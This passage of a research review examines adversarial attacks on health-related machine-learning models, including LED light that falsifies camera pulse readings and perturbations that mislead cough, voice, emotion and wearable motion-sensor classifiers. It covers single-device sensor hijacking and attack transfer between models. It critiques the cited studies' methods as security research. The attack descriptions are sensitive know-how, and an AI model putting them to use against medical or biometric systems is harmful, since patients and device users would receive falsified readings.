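| RPNet | 0.06 | 26.9 | 30% |
| POS | 0.07 | 102.8 | 93% |
| CHROM | 0.16 | 2.7 | 6% |

The worst result came from POS, which has no neural network, so it's doubtful that the experiment exposed the same weakness as the altered panda. A better classifier would recognise the panda, but even a very good pulse reader might be misled by a flickering light, because the light really does make the face change colour rhythmically, and pulse readers look for such rhythms. The altered video still counts as an adversarial example, because the person's heart rate hasn't changed. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have helped to settle the question, but Speth and colleagues don't report one.

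CHROM's resistance comes partly from a filter that removes rhythms below 42 and above 240 beats per minute, which excludes two of the four false rates. Without the filter, its average error was 86 beats per minute. CHROM also partly resisted the two rates that the filter lets through, so the way it combines colours may also help.

Against RPNet, the LED tended to work completely or not at all. Speth and colleagues attribute this to the LED's distance from the face. Another probable cause is that the heart rate is taken from the strongest frequency, so the estimate stays right until the false rhythm becomes stronger than the real one, and then it jumps. In that respect a heart-rate reader behaves more like a classifier than one might expect from a system that outputs a number. When the researchers lit a 3D-printed mask, which has no pulse to compete with the light, RPNet's estimate stayed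 within two beats per minute of the false rate throughout.

Other researchers alter the pulse in videos to protect privacy, since software can infer heart rate and stress from a face without consent (*Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations*, 2025). One method, PulseEdit, spreads a calculated change evenly over the face. According to the survey *Visual Content Privacy Protection* (2023), PulseEdit works poorly against deep-learning pulse readers, which is consistent with the finding that the LED worked better against POS than against RPNet. *Intervention-Based Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) instead edits selected regions of the face and reports a much weaker heart-rate signal afterwards.

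### Coughs, breathing and voices

No published study appears to have measured how often an attack succeeds against a classifier of coughs or breathing. *Securing AI-based Healthcare Systems using Blockchain Technology* (2022), a review, illustrates the danger with a single example, in which adding a frequency to a recording of a cough changes its label from normal to bronchitis.

Chang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis*, ran an adversarial attack, the iterated fast gradient sign method, on lung-sound classifiers to pick out recordings that would help doctors understand the model. A recording that kept its correct label through many steps of the attack was typical of its class, and one that lost it after a step or so was an outlier. Fewer recordings kept their label as the number of steps grew, as one would expect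 of a vulnerable network. But even without an attack, their best network identified only 47% of the recordings correctly, averaged over four classes, where guessing would give 25%, so it is hard to show that small changes break it.

Voice has received more attention. In *Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning-Based Voice Disorder Detection Systems*, Perelli, Panzino and colleagues (2024) tried to make detectors classify healthy voices as disordered. They trained six detectors on two clinical collections of 200 and 520 recordings. White-box attacks fooled the detectors based on MobileNet, a compact image network, with a perturbation budget as small as 0.001, while simpler networks were harder to fool. With a budget of 0.1, projected gradient descent moved the scores towards "disordered", but the single-step attack moved them towards "normal", probably because it overshot.

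Perelli and colleagues also tried cruder changes that need no knowledge of the model. The detectors had correctly recognised 70% to 90% of the samples, and adding a loud, low hum brought that below 40%. Lowering the pitch had a smaller effect. These results show the detectors are fragile, but a loud hum isn't a small change. Some of the alterations may also change the true label, because a disordered voice can itself sound rough or noisy.

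The white-box results also overstate what an attacker could do to a whole recording. The MobileNet detectors split a recording into 200-millisecond snippets that start 40 milliseconds apart, classify each one, and take a majority vote. The researchers let the attacker alter each snippet separately, but in a real recording each moment belongs to five snippets, so a change has to work in enough of them to win the vote.

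There appears to be no published attack on a model that detects Parkinson's disease or depression from the voice. The closest evidence on mood comes from speech-emotion models, which some researchers hope to use for monitoring mental health. *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) tested seven untargeted attacks on models that classify German, Italian and English speech into five emotions. The five white-box attacks reduced average accuracy to 6% to 7% in every language, well below the 20% expected from guessing. One attack that changes a few influential values reduced it to 1% or 2%. In German and Italian, an attack that used only the model's outputs was about as effective as most of the white-box attacks.

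Those attacks altered the spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. Methods from image research are therefore easy to borrow, but neighbouring columns of a spectrogram describe overlapping stretches of sound, so an altered spectrogram may not match any possible sound. Facchinetti and colleagues describe an earlier attack that avoids this problem by altering the sound wave itself. It raised the error rates of two emotion-recognition models from about 15% to between 42% and 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, and examples made to fool one model also fooled the other. *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018) also describes a black-box attack that adds faint noise directly to speech.

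The weakness is well established for emotion models, but it is less clear whether it matters for mental health. The 2024 study used the voices of 40 actors performing set emotions, and the same actor could appear in both the training and the test data. Recognizing emotions in those recordings is a different problem from assessing a depressed person who is talking into a phone.

### Cleaning up the sound first

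Recordings from clinics and homes are noisy, and a health system may clean them before it classifies them. *Improving the Robustness and Clinical Applicability of Automatic Respiratory Sound Classification* (Tzeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a denoising network in front of a lung-sound classifier. In noisy conditions, this improved the classifier's score by 22% on one dataset and 4% on another, and physicians who had the cleaned recordings detected more abnormal sounds. The noise was ordinary hospital noise, such as a stethoscope rubbing on fabric.

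The best evidence of what deliberate noise might do is Schwarzer and colleagues' test of four speech denoisers. Tzeng and colleagues used different denoisers, but both sets include some that work on the sound wave and some that work on the spectrogram. Schwarzer's team adapted projected gradient descent by using a standard measure of speech intelligibility as the loss and a model of human hearing to limit the noise. A loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in time and pitch, so the permitted noise varied over time and across frequencies. They kept it 12 decibels below the level at which it should become audible. The denoisers failed even on speech with almost no background noise, where there is very little to mask the attack.

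Three of the four programs also failed when the researchers simulated playing the attack in a room, with echoes applied to both the speech and the added noise. For this, the researchers had to relax the limit to 6 decibels, which made a slight crackling audible. The fourth program resisted largely because its gradients became too large to compute with, so an attack that doesn't use gradients might work better.

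For lung sounds, though, an attack that added or removed a wheeze and left everything else sounding normal would be more dangerous than one that produced gibberish, since a doctor who hears gibberish will just ask for another recording. The speech results are more reassuring about attacks that aim for a specific output. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make the denoisers output a chosen sentence, their numerical measure indicated success, but the sentence was barely audible.

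### From a research file to a patient's recording

Clinical datasets are often small, which affects both the models and the tests. *Deep Learning-Based Classification of Chest Diseases* describes a cough classifier built from 47 people with tuberculosis, 229 with COVID-19 and 1,498 healthy people. The COVID-19 coughs totaled less than 19 minutes. A model trained on so few patients may pick up on the phone or the room instead of the illness, and small changes can easily disrupt patterns like that. Small datasets also make the tests imprecise. In the smaller of Perelli and colleagues' datasets, a fifth of the recordings were for testing. That included about 20 healthy voices, so each one counts for about five percentage points of the accuracy on healthy voices.

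The people in that cough dataset recorded themselves on smartphones, indoors and outdoors. An app may then compress the file before sending it. Audio compression discards sound that people can't hear, so it could remove the noise added by a well-hidden attack. Video compression could likewise remove colour changes of a single step, although a change spread evenly over the frame may survive better than fine detail. Schwarzer and colleagues list compression and automatic volume control among the effects their simulation left out, and the digital pulse attack was fed directly into the network.

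Playing the attack through a loudspeaker is harder still. Chen and colleagues explain that sound weakens with distance, reflects off surfaces and mixes with other sounds, and that the loudspeaker and microphone distort it. The denoiser attack also needs the recording in advance and took about an hour of computing per clip. Attempts at a universal version did only minor damage. None of this would stop someone who edits a saved file before it reaches the model, such as a patient who wants a particular diagnosis. If nobody will listen to the file, that person can also add much louder noise than the speech researchers allowed themselves.

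The image and speech findings apply almost unchanged when the input is a saved photograph or recording and the attacker knows the neural network's parameters. The networks are often the same, and the attacks need at most a new loss function. The success rates don't carry over, because they depend on the perturbation budget, the data and the model's original accuracy. There is good evidence that attacks transfer between models for skin photographs and some evidence for emotion models, but for coughs and breathing it remains a guess. The pulse experiment is strong evidence that someone can falsify a camera's reading, but much weaker evidence that image classifiers and pulse readers share a flaw.

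## Do attacks designed for images fool motion-sensor models?

Like an image classifier, an activity recogniser takes a fixed-size block of numbers, in this case a window of sensor readings, and outputs one label. An attacker who knows its parameters can therefore run image attacks on it without the rewriting that speech recognisers required, and most researchers have done so with standard attack libraries. The attacks nearly always succeed when the attacker can change the whole window. However, some studies allowed very large changes, and few tested the effect of random noise.

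### Attacks on the whole window

In *Adar*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019) attacked activity recognisers through both summary statistics and the raw signal. Simple attacks cut the accuracy of a deep neural network from 95.1% to 3.4% and that of a convolutional network from 93.1% to 16.8%.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh's 2020 study shows how much success depends on the choice of attack. They trained a small three-layer network on each of three public datasets, using 45 summary statistics per window. One dataset came from 30 people who wore a phone at the waist during six activities. Another, MHEALTH, came from ten people who wore sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. The network was right 82% of the time on the phone data and 97% on MHEALTH. The gradient-sign attacks could move each statistic by up to a quarter of its range. The table gives the success rates on these two datasets.

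| Attack | Phone data, any wrong label | Phone data, "sitting" | MHEALTH, any wrong label | MHEALTH, "sitting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 94.8% | 37.0% | 87.1% | 82.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These success rates count every window, including those the network already misclassified, so an untargeted attack that changed nothing would have scored 18% on the phone data. Image researchers would expect this ranking, since a single large step often misses a chosen label that many small steps reach.

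Recurrent networks, which read a signal one time step at a time, can fail in the same way. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes one that recognised six activities from accelerometer and gyroscope data with 93.4% accuracy. When attacked, the network labelled a recording of someone standing as "walking" with more than 99.99% confidence. This is a single example, so it is little evidence of how often such attacks work.

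A phone's motion sensors can also be used to identify its user from how the phone moves when tapped. Benegui and Ionescu (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification*, used recordings of 200 taps from each of 50 seated people. Each tap's recording lasted 1.5 seconds and contained about 900 accelerometer and gyroscope values. Four convolutional networks, with 4 to 12 layers, misidentified the user for 4% to 8% of the test taps. Each of four attacks raised the error rate to between 99.5% and 100%.

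Those figures are less informative than they look. The gradient-sign attack kept increasing the change until the network failed, so near-total success was almost guaranteed. The paper doesn't report how large the change had to be, which would be more useful to know. The networks also took each tap as a grey-scale picture in which every signal appears several times. A standard image attack can change each copy differently, so the altered picture may not match any readings a phone could produce. The study also counted any wrong identity as a success. A wrong identity is enough to lock an owner out, but a thief would need to be identified as the owner.

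*WearGuard* (2025), which mainly proposes a defence, tested four attacks on several activity datasets and network designs. It reports that the defence recovers more than 85% of the accuracy on unaltered data. This confirms that the attacks lowered accuracy across different models, but doesn't show how far it fell without the defence. The survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025) still describes work on strengthening activity recognisers against attacks as "underexplored".

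### One hacked device out of three

Many activity recognisers combine data from several devices, and an attacker may be able to hack only one. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) studied this case on the MHEALTH dataset in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*. Their model takes ten seconds of data from 23 channels: five on the chest, including two for the ECG, and nine each on the wrist and ankle. The attacker controls the ankle device and can neither see nor change data from the other devices.

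The attack adds a change to the readings $x_t$ at each moment $t$:

$$x'_t = x_t + B\circ G(B\circ x_0,\dots,B\circ x_t)$$

$B$ is a list with a 1 for each hacked channel and a 0 for each of the rest, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. $G$ is a neural network that the attacker trains in advance to push the model towards a chosen label. It uses only past and present readings, so it can work on a live signal. Training it requires data from all 23 channels, but the attacker lacks the victim's chest and wrist readings, so a second network, trained on other people's data, estimates them from the ankle readings.

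When the researchers trained $G$ on the true readings instead of estimates, more than half of the attacks succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities, and every attempt to get arm raising labeled as knee bending worked. Fewer attacks succeeded when the estimates came from a network trained on five people, and fewer still when it was trained on three. With three people, the attacker could still usually turn arm raising into "walking" but mostly failed to turn it into "jogging". The altered ankle readings alone were enough to produce "walking", whereas other labels depended more on the chest and wrist readings.

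The same group then hacked each device in turn in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023). Averaged over all 132 pairs of true and chosen activities, the attack succeeded 83% of the time through the ankle device, 53% through the wrist device and 43% through the chest device. The number of channels can't explain the gap between ankle and wrist, since both devices have nine. The 2023 model could output several activities at once, and an attack counted as successful if the chosen activity's probability exceeded 0.6. The true activity may therefore sometimes have remained among the model's outputs.

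Neither study attacked two devices at once. Controlling a second device shouldn't make a well-designed attack weaker, because the attacker can always leave one device alone, but nobody has measured how much the second device helps the attacker here.

Which device matters most depends on the activities involved. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, measured a similar model's output when one device's data were missing. Without the wrist data, it gave "standing" an average probability of 0.97 when people were sitting and 0.99 when they were raising their arms. In the 2023 attacks, changes to the wrist data turned both activities into "standing" every time. Changes to the ankle data did so for 20% of the sitting windows and none of the arm-raising ones. However, attacks do not always work best through the device the model needs most.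 The model needs the ankle data to distinguish walking from climbing stairs, but changes to the wrist data turned walking into stair climbing more often.

This makes the results harder to interpret. If only the wrist device can distinguish sitting from standing, any accurate model has to rely on it, and a false wrist signal is closer to forged data than to an adversarial example. But in the 2022 study, Kurniawan and colleagues found that the channels that most influenced the model's answer under attack were very different from those that mattered in real recordings of the chosen activity, so the attackers weren't simply imitating that activity.

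This kind of partial control has no close counterpart in image attacks. A camera delivers all its pixels together, so an attacker who can edit the file can edit all of it. The nearest equivalent is an adversarial patch, a printed sticker that changes part of a scene. The rest of the image doesn't show what the sticker covers. The chest and wrist devices, however, record the same movement as the ankle device, so the system can check a suspicious reading from one against the others.

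A more recent paper, *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), reports 96% targeted success on MHEALTH while changing only one sensor at a time. This is poor evidence of a weakness to small changes, because the changes were large. The paper scales each reading to lie between 0 and 1 and lets the attacker move it by up to 0.6. The changes have a reported average $L_2$ norm of 23.1, close to the maximum of 23.2 that would result from moving all 1,500 readings of a three-axis sensor by the full 0.6. The paper calls the changes stealthy because it divides that norm by a data range of about 1,360, which is impossible for data scaled between 0 and 1. It also gives two different figures for the model's accuracy without an attack, 94.3% and 98.2%.

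### Adversarial weakness or ordinary fragility?

If random noise of the same size as an attack would break a model just as badly, the attacker's calculations add nothing, and the model is simply fragile. Benegui and Ionescu didn't compare their attacks with random noise, and neither did Kurniawan and colleagues or the 2025 study of single sensors. Sah and Ghasemzadeh claim that random noise does much less harm, citing image experiments by Szegedy and colleagues. Those experiments are weak evidence for the claim when an attack can move a statistic by a quarter of its range.

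Their own results are a partial substitute. If noise wiped out all the information in a window, a model could only guess, and a guess among six equally common activities is wrong 83% of the time. The basic iterative method made the network wrong on 99.8% of the phone windows, so it must have steered the network away from the right answer. Fragility to noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the result doesn't show that the true label still applied after changes this large.

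The same reasoning doesn't work for user identification, because a random guess among 50 people is wrong 98% of the time. The best evidence there comes from DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that moves an input across the nearest boundary between classes. A disturbance large enough to fool any model would have fooled all four networks, but DeepFool examples made for one network fooled it every time and left the other three with error rates of 5% to 9%, close to their normal rates.

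*Privacy on the Fly* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a proper control because it compares an attack with random noise. It tested models that infer a phone user's gender or whether the user is a child, and no reading could change by more than 5% of its channel's standard deviation. Random noise under that limit overturned 14% of the correct answers about gender and 4% of those about age, while the paper's own attack overturned 40% and 45%. Part of the difference may come from the noise being smaller on average, since a shared upper limit doesn't guarantee equal size, but it is hard to explain a threefold gap on one task and a tenfold gap on the other that way.

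### Do small inputs offer protection?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predict that an attack must change each input more to fool a model with fewer inputs. To estimate the equivalent of a sensor budget on a standard colour image, we can divide it by $\sqrt{150{,}528/d}$, where $d$ is the number of sensor values.

For the 45 statistics that Sah and Ghasemzadeh used, the divisor is about 58. Dividing their budget of 25% of the range by 58 gives 0.43%, roughly the single 8-bit step that fooled the panda classifier. The attack's near-total success is therefore compatible with the theory. Small inputs may well have offered some protection, but the budget was large enough to cancel it.

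Song and colleagues used a far smaller budget, 5% of a standard deviation. That is at most 2.5% of the range, because a standard deviation can't exceed half the range. Their gender model read five seconds of six channels, or at most 1,500 values, so the divisor is at least 10. The equivalent budget on an image is therefore 0.25% of the range or less, which is below one 8-bit step. The attack still overturned 40% of the correct answers, even though the phone had to choose each change before the reading arrived. So a small input doesn't make a motion model safe, even against changes too small to distinguish from the sensor's normal fluctuations.

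A direct test would vary the length of the window and keep everything else the same. Song and colleagues did something similar when they designed an attack for the gender model with the shortest window and tried it on models with windows up to five times as long. At a fixed budget per reading, the theory predicts about 2.2 times as much damage to the longest window, but the success rate fell slightly, from 40% to 36%. This isn't a fair test of the theory, because they didn't redesign the attack for each length.

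### Using the weakness to protect privacy

Song and colleagues designed PATN to protect phone users' privacy. Apps can easily read a phone's motion sensors, and their makers can use open-source models to infer personal traits from the data. PATN slightly alters the readings before an app receives them, so that these models fail while useful functions keep working.

Image attacks did need adapting in the PATN study, mainly because of timing. An ordinary image attack needs the complete input before it can calculate a change, and by then the app already has the readings. PATN uses a recurrent network to predict suitable changes for the next five seconds from the previous 15 seconds of data. The researchers also tried the fast gradient sign method and PGD, calculating the change from past data and applying it to what came next. Each overturned only 24% of the correct gender predictions and 13%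 of the correct age predictions.

The gender data came from 24 people carrying an iPhone during six activities, and the age data came from 1,875 people playing five mobile games. The researchers measured protection with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often. PATN raised this rate from 8.3% to 41.7% for gender and from 7.6% to 46.2% for age. With only two possible answers, the ideal is 50%, the same as guessing, because an app could reverse the answers of a model that was always wrong.

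The altered data remained useful. A step counter that counted 7,916 steps in the original recordings counted 7,937 in the altered ones, and an activity recogniser's equal error rate rose only from 5.1% to 6.6%. The small effect on the activity recogniser is further evidence that the changes exploit something specific to the gender model.

An app can also start its window at any moment, so the window could be misaligned with the changes PATN predicts. Training PATN on overlapping windows largely solved this problem. When the windows were misaligned, PATN turned 39% of correct gender predictions into wrong ones with that training, compared with 31% without it. Against three network designs that PATN had not trained on, the figure was between 29% and 37%.

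A determined app developer would be harder to defend against, because they could train a new model on altered readings with the correct labels. This would be adversarial training used against the phone's owner. PATN's code is public, so the developer could easily produce the altered readings.

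## Does an attack built on one wearable system work on another?

An attacker will seldom have a copy of the model inside another person's watch, but they can build the attack on their own model and hope that it transfers. Most of the evidence on whether this works for motion sensors comes from one project, which Sah and Ghasemzadeh released as a preprint in 2020 and published in revised form as *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024).

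The source is the model used to build an attack, and the target is the model the attack is tried on. In three sets of experiments, source and target differed in one respect: the type of model, the people who supplied the training data, or the sensor's position on the body. In the fourth, the two models were trained on different datasets, so nearly everything differed.

The three datasets were the phone recordings of 30 people; MHEALTH, which has ten people; and Daily Log, in which seven people went about their normal lives with a phone and a watch, worn wherever they liked. The phone recordings and Daily Log each cover six activities. MHEALTH covers eleven, after the researchers dropped one that had too few samples. Every window held 2.56 seconds of accelerometer data.

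Three of the five attacks used follow the sign of the gradient: the single-step method, the basic iterative method, and the momentum version used on the pulse videos. The fourth changes only the few most influential values, and the fifth is the Carlini-Wagner attack. The perturbation budgets were 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, or 5% to 45% of the value range.

### Different models, same data

In the first experiment, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained six kinds of classifier on the same 45 summary statistics. They built attacks with a budget of 0.5 against the neural network and tested them on the other five classifiers. The table gives the success rates on the phone data.

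| Target model | Basic iterative, any wrong label | Momentum, any wrong label | Carlini-Wagner, any wrong label | Basic iterative, "sitting" | Momentum, "sitting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector classifier | 84.8% | 85.8% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 59.4% |
| Logistic regression | 84.1% | 84.7% | 15.2% | 40.0% | 69.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.3% | 87.6% | 7.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| Random forest | 89.8% | 89.9% | 30.4% | 41.6% | 54.9% |
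| Decision tree | 86.0% | 86.5% | 43.7% | 25.0% | 21.4% |

The untargeted rates for the first two attacks, 84% to 90%, were not much higher than the 83% expected from guessing among six activities. On MHEALTH, where a guess among eleven activities is wrong 91% of the time, the same two attacks scored 79% to 86%. Unlike the network under direct attack, these five models did not do much worse than guessing. A change of up to a quarter of the range may have left the windows too distorted for the models to classify.

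The targeted results are better evidence of transfer, because a random guess among six activities would produce "sitting" only 17% of the time. The momentum attack made logistic regression answer "sitting" in 69% of cases on the phone data and 77% on MHEALTH. But the single-step attack produced "sitting" 37% of the time on the network it was built for and 39% to 40% of the time on logistic regression and the random forest, so part of the effect may be that models tend to classify garbled windows as sitting. On Daily Log, no targeted attack worked more than 27% of the time on another model, and most worked less than 10% of the time.

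The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the support vector classifier only 7.6% of the time, as one would expect of examples that stop just past the source model's boundary. DeepFool's tiny changes also failed to transfer between user-identification networks. The decision tree was the exception, fooled 44% of the time. A tree compares each statistic with a fixed threshold, so a tiny change can flip its answer when the statistic is close to the threshold.

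This doesn't fit well with the preprint's advice to prefer decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, which had seemed more robust. They resisted targeted attacks better than logistic regression, but the tree was the most vulnerable to the smallest changes on all three datasets. The 2024 version's recommendations no longer include that advice.

### What counts as a success

The two versions of the study define the success rate differently but report the same figures. In the preprint, an untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any label other than the true one. That definition would count windows the target gets wrong without any attack. According to the 2024 version, the score covers only windows the target classified correctly before the attack.

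The figures fit the 2024 definition. On the phone data, the support vector classifier mislabels 23.6% of windows without any attack. If the score included those errors, the Carlini-Wagner attack could hardly have scored as low as 7.6%. The same reasoning applies to logistic regression and nearest neighbours. The success rates for direct attacks on the neural network come from the same charts, so they probably also leave out windows that the network already misclassified.

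Leaving out the windows that the target already misclassifies is good practice when the target is accurate, and image researchers do the same. It becomes misleading when the target classifies few windows correctly. Suppose a target gets 20 of 100 unaltered windows right and an attack makes it misclassify 18 of those 20. The success rate is 90%, but the attack has raised errors only from 80 to 98.

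### Other people and other body positions

Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested transfer between people by splitting the volunteers in each dataset into two groups and training a convolutional network on each group. Untargeted attacks transferred well between the groups, though less well on Daily Log. Targeted attacks failed on all three datasets. The target networks correctly classified 62% of the other group's unaltered windows on the phone data, 81% on MHEALTH and 34% on Daily Log, so the untargeted scores cover a reasonable share of the data on at least the first two.

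The researchers conclude that individual differences block targeted attacks and suggest that a model personalised to its user would be safer. That is plausible, but they compared two groups of strangers and did not test a personalised model.

The body-position experiments used the three MHEALTH sensors. The second column below gives the target's accuracy on unaltered windows from the source's position, and the last two columns give the highest success rates among all attacks and budgets.

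| Source → target | Target's accuracy on unaltered source windows | Any wrong label | "Sitting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest → left ankle | 18.8% | 40% | almost 0% |
| Right wrist → chest | 23.6% | over 90% | 80% |
| Left ankle → right wrist | 19.9% | 98% | 0% |

Under the 2024 definition, all the untargeted rates in this table apply to between a fifth and a quarter of the windows. The chest model misclassifies 76% of wrist windows without an attack, and an attack that succeeds on 90% of the rest raises the error rate by about 21 percentage points. On ankle windows, the chest model's error rate is 81% without an attack, and the most successful attack raises it by about 7.5 percentage points.

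The remaining windows may also be unrepresentative. With eleven roughly equally common activities, a model that recognised only two of them would be right 18% of the time. The 98% success rate might therefore apply to only two or three activities, and the study doesn't report which.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that the attack transfers from wrist to chest because those sensors are close together, and fails from chest to ankle because those sensors are far apart. The ankle-to-wrist result contradicts this for untargeted attacks. The attack reached 98%, the highest of the three figures, even though those sensors are also far apart.

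For targeted attacks the pattern does match, but it rests on one success and two failures, and the researchers tested each pair of positions in only one direction and with only one target activity. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is the angle of the devices. An accelerometer on a motionless body registers little except gravity, so "sitting" is mostly a matter of how the device is tilted. If the wrist and chest devices happened to lie at similar angles when people sat, an attack that imitated sitting at the wrist would also look like sitting at the chest, however far apart the devices were. Repeating the experiment with "walking" as the target, or with one device turned on its strap, would help separate the two explanations.

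They argue more broadly that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. As evidence, they plot each target model's accuracy on unaltered source data against the success rate of targeted attacks, and report that the two rise together. The results for people and body positions don't fit this pattern. Models trained on different people classified each other's data far more accurately than the wrist and chest models did, yet targeted attacks failed between people and succeeded up to 80% of the time from wrist to chest.

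A more basic limitation is that the attacks appear to start from the source system's own windows, so the chest model receives altered wrist data. A real attacker would alter the readings from the victim's device. An experiment that matched this would start with chest windows, which the chest model classifies correctly 99% of the time, and use a wrist model only to calculate the change. It would test whether changes calculated on the wrist model fool the chest model, separately from whether the chest model can classify wrist data.

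### A different dataset altogether

In the last experiment, the source and target models were convolutional networks of the same design, trained on different datasets. The table shows how often the single-step attack produced any wrong label on the target.

| Source → target | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone data → MHEALTH | 0.1% | 0.9% | 12.0% | 36.2% |
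| MHEALTH → Daily Log | 24.4% | 30.8% | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| Daily Log → phone data | 11.8% | 27.9% | 51.2% | 82.5% |

When attacks built on the phone data were tried on the MHEALTH model, none worked on more than 0.2% of windows at the smallest budget, and the best worked on 40% at the largest. Targeted attacks never worked. From MHEALTH to Daily Log, the results were very similar for targeted attacks and at the largest budget. At the smallest budget, the gradient-sign attacks worked on 21% to 26% of windows, more than a hundred times the rate on the MHEALTH model, although Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe the two sets of results as very similar overall.

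This also weakens another of their recommendations, that designers train on large datasets collected in daily life because such systems proved more robust. Daily Log is the largest of the three datasets and MHEALTH the smallest, but the MHEALTH model was harder to fool at small budgets. The comparison is rough because the attacks came from different sources.

A model can have an attack success rate near zero without being robust. Suppose the MHEALTH model labels almost every window from the phone dataset "standing" because the data look nothing like its training data. It will be right about the people who really were standing, and a small change to the input won't alter the label. Both targeted and untargeted attacks would succeed close to 0% of the time, even though the model would be useless.

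At the other extreme, 82.5% is almost exactly what guessing among six activities would produce. With a budget of 0.9, the single-step attack moves each reading by almost half the range of the data, unless the reading reaches the limit of that range first, so little of the original movement may survive.

The few targeted successes between datasets look like accidents. From Daily Log to the phone data, the single-step attack at a budget of 0.1 produced "sitting" on 0.4% of windows in the source model and 11.5% in the target model. Since the attack almost never worked on its source, the higher rate on the target is probably not transfer. The iterative attack worked on its source, but as the budget rose, its success rate climbed from 52% to 97% on the source and fell from 11.7% to 4.2% on the target.

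Sah and Ghasemzadeh defend the large budgets by noting that an iterative attack with a budget of 0.9 moves each reading by only 0.018 per step. But the attack takes 50 steps, which add up to 0.9 if they all go in the same direction. Sah and Ghasemzadeh also plot examples in which the result stays close to the original. These show that some changes were smaller than the limit, but not that this is generally true.

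The researchers also did not test a stronger attack available to their hypothetical attacker, who could train a substitute model on the target model's outputs. A substitute that has learned from the victim's own kind of data should be a better basis for an attack than a model trained on another dataset. The low transfer rates between datasets therefore don't guarantee safety against an attacker who owns the same watch as the victim.

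### How images compare

Attacks on images don't transfer reliably either. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked more than a hundred attack methods by building attacks on ResNet-50 and testing them on other networks. The perturbation budget was 16/255, or 6% of the value range, which is slightly more than the smallest wearable budget and a seventh of the largest.

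| Attack built on ResNet-50 | On ResNet-50 itself | On VGG-16 | On ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Basic iterative | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| GRA, a later refinement | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

VGG-16 is a convolutional network, like ResNet-50. ViT is a transformer, which relates distant parts of the picture to one another. The older attacks rarely fooled it.

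On both images and motion data, the basic iterative method beats the single-step attack on the source model but usually loses to it on the target, presumably because its many small steps fit the change too closely to the source model's quirks. Adding momentum recovers much of the lost success on the target. In transfers from the phone data to MHEALTH at the largest budget, the basic iterative method scored 26%, the single-step attack 36% and the momentum version 40%, the same ranking as on VGG-16. Wearable researchers could probably improve their results by borrowing newer attacks from image research, and Sah and Ghasemzadeh acknowledge that better attacks might succeed where theirs failed.

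But the success rates can't be compared directly. The image models were all trained on the same images, so their closest counterpart is the first wearable experiment, but that experiment attacked summary statistics with four times the budget. For motion data with a small budget, the best evidence is the PATN privacy attack, which overturned about a third of the correct gender predictions made by models it wasn't built on, though those models were also trained on the same kind of data as the attack.

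Attacks on medical images seem at first to transfer much better. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven networks using images of skin, tissue, retinas and chests. Attacks built on one convolutional network succeeded on another 76% to 79% of the time, and attacks built on one transformer succeeded on another 91% to 93% of the time. These rates barely moved as the allowed change to the image rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues take this as a sign that success depends little on the size of the change.

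A simpler explanation is that the networks could not classify the images even before the attack. They were trained on everyday photographs and not trained further on medical images. The success rate counts every wrong answer after the attack, and the paper doesn't report accuracy without one. A network that can't distinguish the classes would produce the same flat line without an attack, so these figures are a poor basis for judging attacks on wearables.

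### When attacker and target share a pretrained model

In the cases so far, the attacker and the target trained their models separately. That is becoming less typical, because developers increasingly start from a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a very large collection of mostly unlabelled data. The model's main part, the encoder, turns a stretch of signal into a list of numbers, and the developer adds a small classifier for the task. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen such models for body signals, including one that Google trained on 40 million hours of data from 165,000 Fitbit users.

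Models may be vulnerable to the same changes because they rely on the same fragile features. If so, attacks should transfer better between systems built on a shared encoder, because those systems all use its features. An attacker who can download the encoder can also compute exact gradients through most of the victim's model.

Image researchers already treat attacks that carry over between systems as a standard threat. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who uses a public encoder to make adversarial examples that work on any system built on it, even after the developer has trained the encoder further. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports that earlier attacks of this kind were untargeted, and it aims to force an answer the attacker chooses.

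The closest test on body signals uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) consider a developer who builds a private system on a public EEG encoder. The attacker has the encoder and a few labelled recordings for the same task, but cannot see or query the private system.

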